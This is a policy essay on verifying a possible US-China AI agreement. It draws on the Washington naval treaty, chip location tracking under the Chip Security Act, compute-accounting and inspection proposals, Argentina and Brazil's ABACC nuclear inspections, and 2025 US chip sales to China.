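The week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, used this history to argue against any binding AI agreement with China. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", describes two ways such agreements fail and leave the honest party behind. One party may leave and build freely while its former partners remain constrained, as Japan did, or it may stay and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly developed biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention that banned them.

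The article argues that AI is exposed to both dangers because nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules. Battleships could be weighed, but AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because the number of parameters (internal numbers) in a model is a poor guide to what it can do. R Street would therefore limit the talks to crisis channels, shared concerns and voluntary norms, with the Cold War hotline as the example to follow. It also worries that the US Treasury, which was leading the talks, would want binding commitments because they look like results.

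Part of the naval argument contradicts the text of the treaty. Under Article XXIII, a country had to give two years' notice to leave, and its departure ended the treaty for everyone. Japan's former partners were therefore free to build from the same day as Japan, and they had two years to prepare. In 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited the size of their battleships and guns. But they chose those limits knowing that Japan was outside the treaty, and they allowed themselves bigger guns if it stayed out.

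R Street has a better point about habits. Goldstein and Maurer write that the naval limits contributed to slow rearmament by Britain and the United States in the 1930s. When Japan walked out in 1936, few people in either country seemed worried. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes a Washington newspaper that saw "no cause for excitement". The next year, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size. After years of planning around a limit, a government can be slow to respond to a rival's exit even when it has every legal right to do so.

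Still, after the treaty the three largest navies began no new battleships until 1937, apart from the two promised to Britain in the *Mutsu* bargain. Goldstein and Maurer credit the conference with averting a race in "monster capital ships". The treaty doesn't deserve all the credit, because Congress had already turned against naval spending and Japan was short of money. Some of the competition also moved to cruisers and submarines. But R Street compares the treaty with an imagined world in which the United States builds freely and Japan does not. The realistic alternative in 1922 was that both would build, at least until one ran out of money.

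The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so its failure supports a narrower conclusion than the one R Street draws. It is a reason to inspect, or to refuse limits that nobody can inspect. Proposed AI limits mostly cover chips and training computation, which are easier to measure than a model's abilities. The main dispute is whether inspectors could measure them reliably enough, and the Washington treaty's record on battleships can't settle that.

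### Writing a ratio into a limit

The Washington treaty set unequal limits on total tonnage, but its limits on individual ships were the same for every country. None could build a capital ship above 35,000 tons or fit guns larger than 16 inches. Kanji campaigned against the totals rather than the ship limits, because the totals could be read as a ranking of countries. A cap on each AI training run resembles the limit on each ship, while a cap on a country's stock of chips resembles the limit on total tonnage. A cap on training runs is easier to sign, but it leaves the country with more chips free to keep its advantage, so negotiators may end up discussing totals anyway.

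They would then have to decide what to count. In 1921 Japan's delegates claimed that their navy had 70.5 per cent of existing American strength. The Americans got a lower figure because they also counted ships under construction, and the United States had more of these. Governments would face the same question about chips on order, and each would know in advance which answer favoured it.

Basing quotas on existing strength would also put China in a much worse starting position than Japan's. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10. A freeze would set China's quota at 10 per cent of the American one. To reach the 60 per cent that so offended Japan's navy, China would have to grow sixfold while the United States stood still, or the United States would have to cut its stock to about 17 units. An American president would find either hard to defend. Winning such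 terms would be an extraordinary success for a Chinese leader, but the agreement would still rank China second.

Article XIX suggests that a treaty can soften a lower quota by compensating the state in something the quota doesn't measure. No one could easily convert an unfortified Guam into tons of battleship, so the minister could claim that Japan had come out even. But the compensation got little attention afterward, while the ratio came up again at every conference. By 1930 Japan's government was defending the ratio to a navy that had heard for eight years from the government's opponents what it meant.

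## Chip tracking and the question of who inspects

The naval powers of 1922 could rely on each other's reports because battleships are hard to hide. AI chips are much easier to hide, so a limit on them would need inspectors or some form of tracking. In the summer of 2025 China objected loudly to an American idea for tracking chips, although the tracking could have shown little more than which country a chip was in.

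### The summons

In May 2025 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on exported chips. In July the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring the same idea.

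On 31 July, about a week after the plan came out, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip. (A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its security.) The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts had revealed Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies to be "already mature". The statement offered no technical evidence from the H20 itself. A summons can come before a formal security review, though it is not a penalty in Chinese law. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese companies then had to remove its products.

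Nvidia denied the charge the same evening. The following week it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) reports that the company also urged American policymakers to drop such ideas. Nvidia's post compared building in a remote off switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia did not object to "optional software features, controlled by the user", which it did not count as backdoors.

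Chinese state media treated tracking and remote shutdown as one plan. Xinhua's *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* claimed that the bill could allow chips to be disabled remotely without the user's consent, which went well beyond the requirement lawmakers had written. Xinhua had a stronger point when it cited reports that American authorities had secretly put trackers in chip shipments they thought might end up in China. In one 2024 case, some of the trackers were inside the servers. After that, an American promise that a chip reports only its location was bound to be hard to believe.

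### From optional to compulsory

The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version did not force companies to install tracking or shutdown technology, and it let their existing security practices count, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a congressional press release, still described location verification as a requirement. The two accounts may both be right, since Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that companies would need some way of knowing where their chips are, but could use site inspections or sworn statements instead of signals from the chip.

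In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The chip bill would now require "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

Nvidia changed its position too. In March its industry association had called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The company had built suitable software by December 2025, when Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described it as an optional update.

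On 30 November 2026, with Congress asking how its chips had reached China, Nvidia made the software compulsory for AI cloud companies outside the United States. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) says that the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, lets American export officials audit the chips and covers more than 100,000 of them. (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the rule applies to only some of these companies.)

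Fleet Intelligence is still software and cannot turn a chip off. But Nvidia defended such tools in 2025 by saying that customers chose and controlled them, and many customers no longer have that choice. Anyone in Beijing who doubted that defense could reasonably feel vindicated.

### How a location check can look like spying

The basic check uses a secret cryptographic key contained in every advanced chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with the key, and the server measures how long the answer took. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai.

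An owner can delay an answer, but that only makes the chip seem further away. Copying the key would work better, because a machine in Singapore could then answer for a chip in China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), adds that an owner could use unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over the servers that do the timing.

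Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "not invasive", because nobody has to enter the building or read the owner's files. They rate an inspector's visit "invasive". These ratings describe access fairly, but China summoned Nvidia over a proposal for the less invasive kind of check. Beijing objected more to who would get the results than to the access required.

A single chip's rough location is harmless, but a record of all of them would show where a country keeps its computing power, which military planners would find useful. Owners also can't easily tell what else the software sends. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), Fleet Intelligence collects power use, temperature and system configuration as well as network delay. Power readings can help show how heavily a data centre is being used. Customers can use the tool to prove that they are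 complying. But the data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, as 聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains.

Another fear is that tracking will lead to further demands. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to check that it has a valid licence before going online. This would be close to the remote off switch that the Chinese regulator complained about, because the chip would need permission to start.

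The checks are also one-sided. No American data centre reports its location to Beijing, and the checks are meant to enforce a policy that China calls containment. Even if they were carried out honestly, they would still remind everyone which country sets the rules. Checks on a mutual limit would serve a different purpose, but the choice of inspector would still matter.

### What inspectors would check

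Two reports describe how governments could verify a mutual limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how to locate chips, rule out large training runs and test each other's models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, draws on interviews with 18 experts to describe six "layers" of verification. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Both reports assume that a well-funded government is trying to cheat.

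Governments would keep a registry of chips and their locations, as in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make the chips and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites. The registry has to start from a reliable count, taken at the factories or from owners' reports that inspectors check.

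**On-site inspection.** Inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspections take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between visits.

**Records of chip use.** Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, which they call compute accounting. A data centre logs its work, inspectors verify samples of the log, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

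The log has to be very accurate. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. By the arithmetic in MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so reaching the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 269,000 chip-hours. If inspectors confirm 95 per cent of the month's work, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are enough to break the cap, so they would have to confirm more than 96 per cent. If a cheat can spread the forbidden run over a year, inspectors would have to confirm about 99.7 per cent. A low cap therefore requires inspectors to look much more closely at ordinary commercial work, which makes the inspections harder to defend at home.

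Some methods would confirm that a country had kept a rule without revealing its models or data. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the logged work, in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, and see whether the results matched. They could also test a model inside a sealed part of a chip that runs only code approved by both sides. A third method would limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, which inspectors could verify by checking the cables rather than the code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link can carry a chatbot's replies, which are a few kilobytes each, but it would be too slow for ordinary training, in which chips exchange corrections to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, that could mean 200 gigabytes at every step.

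*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world to help show that the operator ran no undeclared work. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a piece of data, lets someone confirm later that a record is genuine but doesn't reveal the record itself. The method is meant to remove one of the hardest requirements, a processor that both sides trust.

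These methods differ in what the inspected country has to let outsiders hold, see and say:

| Method | Who holds the equipment | Who sees the data | Who can announce a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry | Owners keep the chips, and a registrar keeps the list | The registrar, and any government entitled to a copy | The registrar, if a count doesn't match |
| On-site inspection | The host, apart from the inspectors' cameras | Inspectors, who see the building as well as the chips | The inspectors' employer |
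| Records of chip use | The operator keeps the logs, and inspectors need a computer to test them | Whoever runs that computer | Whoever compares the results |
| Confidential checks | The host, using devices that both sides have examined | Ideally nobody, since inspectors get only a pass or a fail | Either government, if the device reports to both |

The last row is the easiest to accept politically but the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the equipment-based layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe need years of work, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments that wanted a limit soon would therefore have to rely on people walking through data centres, probably the hardest sort of check for a leader to explain. Whistleblowers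 and interviews are also available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that can punish people who talk.

### Auditors from outside government

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that could be running within about a year. They wrote about American export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces with a small budget and old technology. They would divide the work among BIS, the exporting companies and independent auditors whom BIS would accredit, though no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

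The timing check is the cheapest way to monitor many chips at once. It would cost less than $1 million to develop and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run, and engineers have already built a rough version for H100s. It works only when chips are switched on and connected, so it can't detect chips stored in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a first alarm, followed by a video inspection or a visit if something looked wrong. They think all these checks could later help to monitor an international agreement.

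Auditors would need to be good at spotting fakes. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to prosecutors, the scheme included filling a site with dummy servers that carried the labels and serial numbers of the missing ones, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. AI can also generate a convincing picture of a data centre in real time, so an auditor inspecting by video would ask for something unpredictable, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

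Even an independent auditor would not look neutral in Beijing if the US Commerce Department had accredited it. Under another proposal, BIS would pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it in for examination, which would prove that the chip was still in the country. The test is clever and would disturb a data centre very little, but the owner would send the chip to an American embassy or consulate. No Chinese leader could defend that, though sending it to a depot run by an international agency might be tolerable.

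An agency could take over the timing check in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip companies to set up the servers that do the timing, but the cost of having an agency run them instead would be trivial for a treaty between the United States and China.

### The rival, a joint team or an agency

American inspectors would have every reason to search a Chinese data centre thoroughly, and Washington would believe their findings, but they would also have every reason to look at things unrelated to the limit. Letting Chinese inspectors into data centres in Virginia on the same terms would be fairer but would give each president something new to explain. If Washington then accused Beijing of a violation, much of the world would see the accusation as part of their usual quarrel, and Beijing could deny it with few consequences.

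A jointly staffed team is a better compromise than it looks. The host's own officials would take part in each visit and sign the report, so the public would not see foreigners searching the place alone. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a shared agency for decades. The team could also recruit from the two countries that know most about large AI systems. The weakness is that both governments have to agree on what the team found. If the host's officials refuse to sign, there will be two rival reports, and each public will probably believe its own government's. The team could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which measurements count as a violation and publishing the measurements automatically.

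The usual model for an international inspector is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, and uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, with extra scrutiny when a data centre misses a report or its activity doesn't match its declared work, or when a training run passes an agreed threshold. Fixed triggers should make inspections easier to accept politically, because the host can tell its public that a rule triggered the visit, and no government has to make an accusation.

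*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also favours international inspectors, because a country might be too lenient with itself and a foreign authority might go too far. One option it describes is a search warrant from an international judge whom the host country had agreed to appoint. If China had helped to choose the judge, complying with a warrant would look less like giving in to the United States.

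The paper's other model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, and finding nothing embarrasses the accuser. An AI agency could avoid some of this by choosing many sites at random, so that a visit would not suggest the host was under suspicion.

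A neutral inspector helps only if governments think it will catch cheats. In the original example of the acceptance rule, the offer came to −2, with a political cost of 5. Suppose a neutral agency cuts the political cost to 2, but the government thinks the agency would miss so much cheating that the security benefit falls from 4 to 2. The government still refuses, because the sum is 2 + 3 − 4 − 2 = −1. A more capable agency that left the security benefit at 4 would bring the sum to +1. Confidential checks could raise it further by lowering the material cost, which includes the risk of losing secrets.

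### Who could do the job

No existing agency has the staff or tools to carry out the inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes surprise visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and monitoring for active deception. The researchers who devised the scale say that audits at this level are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Most people who understand large AI clusters work for the companies that an agency would inspect, and the agency would struggle to match their pay.

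*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while AI has no equivalent test for whether a system will cause harm. That gap, like R Street's point about tonnage, matters less for a compute limit, because an agency that only had to count chips and hours of work could start with a narrower set of skills. The compute accounting example shows, however, that counting is not easy.

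The supply chain is a harder problem for a neutral agency. Advanced AI chips come mainly from American designers and Taiwanese factories, so an agency that read a chip's own security reports would be relying on equipment that Beijing already suspects. It could run every timing server itself and still depend on keys that Nvidia had put in the chips. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the main weaknesses of checks built into chips. One possible remedy is scanning a finished chip and comparing it with its published design, but researchers cannot yet do this reliably. Taps and sensors outside the chip are more promising, because engineers from both countries could examine them before installation. If China moves to its own chips, Washington will have the same worry about reports from Chinese hardware.

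An agency would also need somewhere to repeat the logged work. If it used a data centre in a neutral country, both governments would have to send samples of their companies' most valuable code there. Each would suspect the other of having recruited someone on the staff or put pressure on the host. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically guard, so that they would rely less on the host's good faith.

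An agency might also need help from the national intelligence services that MIRI's draft relies on. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities. The IAEA now considers a much wider range of information about each country. An AI agency that did the same would probably get many of its best tips about China from American intelligence, and it would look less neutral to Beijing the more often those tips led to inspections.

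## Argentina and Brazil's mutual nuclear inspections

Most countries opened their whole nuclear programmes to the IAEA under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but Argentina and Brazil refused to do so for more than twenty years. After setting up a shared inspection agency in 1991, they let in each other's inspectors, alongside the IAEA's, to check much the same things that NPT inspections covered.

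### The charge of discrimination

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty doesn't oblige them to admit inspectors. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA check all its nuclear material. Argentina and Brazil called this discriminatory and stayed out. A Brazilian nationalist could say that the NPT set his country's quota at zero, lower than the 60 per cent quota Katō Kanji had objected to in 1922.

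Argentina and Brazil also had practical reasons to resist. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge trace the two countries' plans for independent nuclear programmes to the 1940s. Both wanted energy for their industries, and each suspected that the other's programme was not entirely peaceful. The most sensitive step was enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the type that splits most readily. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can be modified to enrich it for bombs.

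Argentina and Brazil objected to more than unequal treatment. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, treats all the countries of the region alike, but it originally let members request special inspections of one another. The two countries thought such requests could themselves cause conflicts. Amendments later made the IAEA solely responsible for these inspections.

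### From presidential visits to a joint agency

Argentina and Brazil signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when both had military governments. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* lists three crises that could have set off a nuclear competition: a dispute over the Itaipu dam, Argentina's announcement that it could enrich uranium, and the discovery of shafts at Cachimbo in Brazil that looked suitable for a nuclear test. By the time the shafts were discovered, both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. The two presidents had met at the border in November 1985 to open a bridge, and issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy the next day.

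Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment centre at Aramar the following year. Neither site was under IAEA inspection, according to Infobae's *La relación estratégica entre Argentina y Brasil en materia nuclear* (2021). The presidents could verify very little on a tour, but each government showed its rival a plant that it was still keeping from the IAEA, and could do so with little embarrassment because it was hosting a guest.

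Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, turned the visits into a system of inspections. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, a November 1990 declaration set up common accounts of nuclear material, began reciprocal inspections, and started talks with the IAEA. In July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement renouncing nuclear explosives of any kind. It created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check compliance.

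The bilateral agreement took effect on 12 December 1991. The next day Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which entered into force in March 1994 and brought in the IAEA's inspectors. Infobae says Argentina and Brazil negotiated it as if they were a single delegation, so neither had to deal with the IAEA alone.

The agreement's wording also made it easier to defend. The preamble to ABACC's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* makes the two countries' own accounting system the basis of the IAEA's work. It says they had "voluntarily requested" IAEA safeguards, as these checks are usually called, and recalls their right to use nuclear energy "without discrimination". A president could say that his country had invited the inspectors on terms it had helped to write.

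### How ABACC works

Two members from each country sit on the commission that governs ABACC. Six Argentines and six Brazilians run its secretariat, and the two most senior swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. Each country nominates its own inspectors, and the commission appoints them to inspect plants in the other country. The inspectors work part-time. Most come from jobs in the nuclear industry, which ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says makes them more effective.

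On a typical visit, inspectors compare a plant's records with the nuclear material it holds. They measure the radiation from containers, take samples for a laboratory, and put seals on whatever should stay shut until the next visit. In 2024, ABACC made 1,581 such measurements and applied 1,265 seals. It owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras installed in the two countries. Inspectors also visit to confirm that a plant's layout matches the design its operator declared.

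The rules are the same for both countries, but the amount of inspection is not:

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facilities subject to inspection | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections (included above) | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Argentine inspectors spent about two and a half times as many days in Brazil as Brazilian inspectors spent in Argentina, though Brazil has half as many facilities. One reason was that a Brazilian power station, Angra 2, was moving used fuel into dry storage, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously from April to September. The gap resulted from the work each plant was doing. A Brazilian politician could still present it as a grievance, but no article of the treaty requires more inspection of Brazil than of Argentina, whereas an article of the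 naval treaty limited Japan to fewer ships.

This work takes few people. In 2024, ABACC used 55 of its 100 available inspectors, for a total of 543 inspector-days. They checked 4,655 "significant quantities" of material. One significant quantity is roughly enough to make a bomb possible, though ordinary reactor fuel would first need a lot of further processing. ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections with 98 inspectors in 2025.

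The IAEA takes part in joint inspections and shares much of the equipment with ABACC, but it draws its own conclusions. Its independence guards against two failures that mutual inspection alone cannot prevent. Argentina's government might overlook a Brazilian violation for the sake of good relations, or both governments might decide to cheat and not report each other. ABACC's commission is evenly split between the two countries, so either could probably block an unwelcome finding, much as the United States and China could in MIRI's draft treaty. But neither country can stop the IAEA from reporting to its own board.

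### Screens at Resende

In April 2004, IAEA inspectors visited a new Brazilian enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* (2004), Brazil used panels to block their view of many parts of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Brazilian officials said the design was their own and that competitors might copy it. One official later told TerraDaily that magnets held up both ends of the spinning part, and that Brazil believed nobody else had done this.

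Inspectors can learn a good deal about a machine they can't see by measuring what goes in and what comes out. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium enter a plant. About 0.711 per cent of it, or 7.11 kilograms, is uranium-235. If the plant produces 111 kilograms of fuel enriched to 4 per cent, the fuel contains 4.44 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 889 kilograms leave as waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235, or 2.67 kilograms. The two amounts add up to the 7.11 kilograms that entered, so none is missing.

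Brazil offered to let IAEA inspectors test the uranium going into and coming out of the centrifuges, as well as the plant's surroundings, according to a Brazilian diplomat cited in Latin American Studies' *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*. He said Brazilians felt "almost offended" by the suspicion.

The sums would still balance if an operator secretly fed in extra uranium and took the product out through another pipe. Inspectors need to see the pipework to rule this out. In October 2004 Brazil reportedly let them view the pipes and valves but kept other parts of the centrifuges covered (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, 2005). The Los Angeles Times (2004) called the compromise then under discussion "adequate -- but not unfettered -- access". The plant opened in May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*).

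Both sides claimed to have held firm. Brazilian officials said the IAEA had become more flexible, and an IAEA spokeswoman answered that the agency would not compromise on its technical requirements. Both claims could be true, because the IAEA needed to know where the uranium went, while Brazil wanted to hide how the machines worked. The idea of checking an AI data centre's cables but not its code relies on the same separation between what inspectors need to know and what the other side wants to hide.

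Brazil defended the panels at Resende by pointing out that inspectors had accepted the same ones at its pilot plant in Aramar. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that no plant's uranium accounts balance exactly, and that the discrepancy could be considerable at Resende but was fairly small at the pilot plant, which had few centrifuges. Inspectors also can't tell from outside whether the panels protect an invention or hide a stolen one, and the Wisconsin Project suspects that they hid where the design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge developer, whom Germany wanted for selling blueprints to Iraq. The Wisconsin Project sees evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil as well.

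Joint inspection did not permanently end Brazil's wariness of foreign inspectors, since the quarrel broke out ten years after the four-party agreement took effect. But it did give Brazil a better defence. In April 2004 the foreign ministry could answer doubts about Resende by citing its record with ABACC as well as with the IAEA, as Agência Brasil's *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004) reports. Both countries also rejected the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, according to Costa, whose study covers 1995 to 2008.

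### Was it the form of inspection?

Argentina and Brazil may have changed their minds because inspecting each other as equals hurt neither country's pride. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* calls this the "neighbour-watching neighbour" principle. It says that scientists from the two countries designed the inspections and persuaded their governments, which later joined the global system "as one front".

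The dates give this some support. By March 1994 both countries had renounced nuclear explosives and accepted what Nuclear Engineering International calls the technical equivalent of full IAEA safeguards, which is most of what the NPT would have required. But Argentina didn't join the NPT until 1995, and Brazil until 1998. For about four years Brazil met nearly all the treaty's obligations while still refusing to join, so its objection can't have been only to the inspections. However, ratification can be slow for more ordinary reasons, and Argentina's delay was short. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that when Brazil finally joined, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said this would have been unthinkable 15 years earlier.

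The other explanation is that the inspections were easy to accept because the two countries had little weapons ambition left to give up. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that they had been political rivals but never nuclear ones. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that some Brazilian officers wanted a weapons programme one day but never gained much influence. The navy, which won control of the nuclear programme from the 1970s onwards, argued against a bomb because it wanted reactors for submarines. Some of this evidence comes from the memories of former officials, who may remember themselves as more peaceful than they were.

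Military governments signed the 1980 agreement, which weakens the case that civilian rule explains the two countries' cooperation. Civilian rule probably mattered more for the later visits to secret plants and the inspections. These all happened under elected or civilian presidents, who had less reason to protect military projects. The Wilson Center also mentions Nicholas Wheeler's hypothesis that leaders of rival states can build trust by meeting face to face. If he is right, the presidents' visits may have built more trust than the structure of ABACC did.

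These explanations can all be partly true, and the acceptance rule shows how they might fit together. Suppose inspection gave each country a security benefit of 2 at a material cost of 1, with no relief offered. If the NPT's division of states into two classes made the political cost 3, the sum would be 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, and each government would refuse. If a joint agency cut the political cost to 0.5, the sum would be +0.5, and each government would accept. The form of inspection decides the outcome in this example only because the material cost is so low. At a material cost of 4, each government would refuse even if the political cost were zero.

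### How far the example carries over to AI

Writers on AI seem to have borrowed more from the IAEA than from ABACC. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the four-party agreement in its references. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an international AI agency with inspection powers, but expects it to consist of American allies without China. The obstacles it names are general antagonism between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. It suggests the chip controls could encourage other states to join.

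An agency of that kind might work well among its members, but it would invite the complaint that Argentina and Brazil made about the NPT, that a group of countries with the best technology was setting the terms on which others could have it. ABACC instead started with the two rivals.

The United States and China would find that much harder. Argentina and Brazil are neighbours with roughly comparable nuclear programmes, so each could learn about as much from inspections as it had to reveal. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so an equal right to inspect would open many more valuable sites to China than to the United States. Argentina and Brazil also had no nuclear weapons to give up, and neither relied on its nuclear programme for military standing. The United States and China both expect AI to matter in war, and their companies have already trained models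 above the cap in MIRI's draft.

Another difficulty is that inspections can take years to arrange. Fourteen years passed between the first agreement in 1980 and the arrival of IAEA inspectors under the four-party agreement. The IAEA took about thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for such inspections.

ABACC's staffing would also be awkward to copy. Its inspectors come from the nuclear industry and return to it afterwards, which works when the two countries' industries hardly compete. In AI, an Alibaba engineer could spend a week inspecting a Microsoft data centre and then return to work at Alibaba, which competes with Microsoft.

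## US chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other without asking for anything else in return. China would probably want something in exchange for accepting a limit on AI, and American chips are an obvious offer. Washington relaxed its chip controls twice in 2025, first for the weak H20 and then for the much stronger H200, without asking for any limit on AI. Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20, and later let in only a small part of the H200 supply. Easing controls can evidently go wrong even when the other side doesn't have to concede anything.

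### The H20 and the "addicted" remark

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, within American export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the sales anyway, with no grace period for orders already placed. Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of unsold stock because the chip had no other buyers, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* reports that Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Chinese companies had learned that Washington could block chips they had already ordered, even chips designed to comply with its rules.

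In mid-July Nvidia announced that the administration had promised to license the H20 after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the reversal on television on 15 July. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) quotes him as saying that the United States was selling China only its "fourth best" chips, and that it aimed to sell enough of them that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Quartz reports that he also said China was capable of building its own chips, so American companies had to stay one step ahead to keep their customers.

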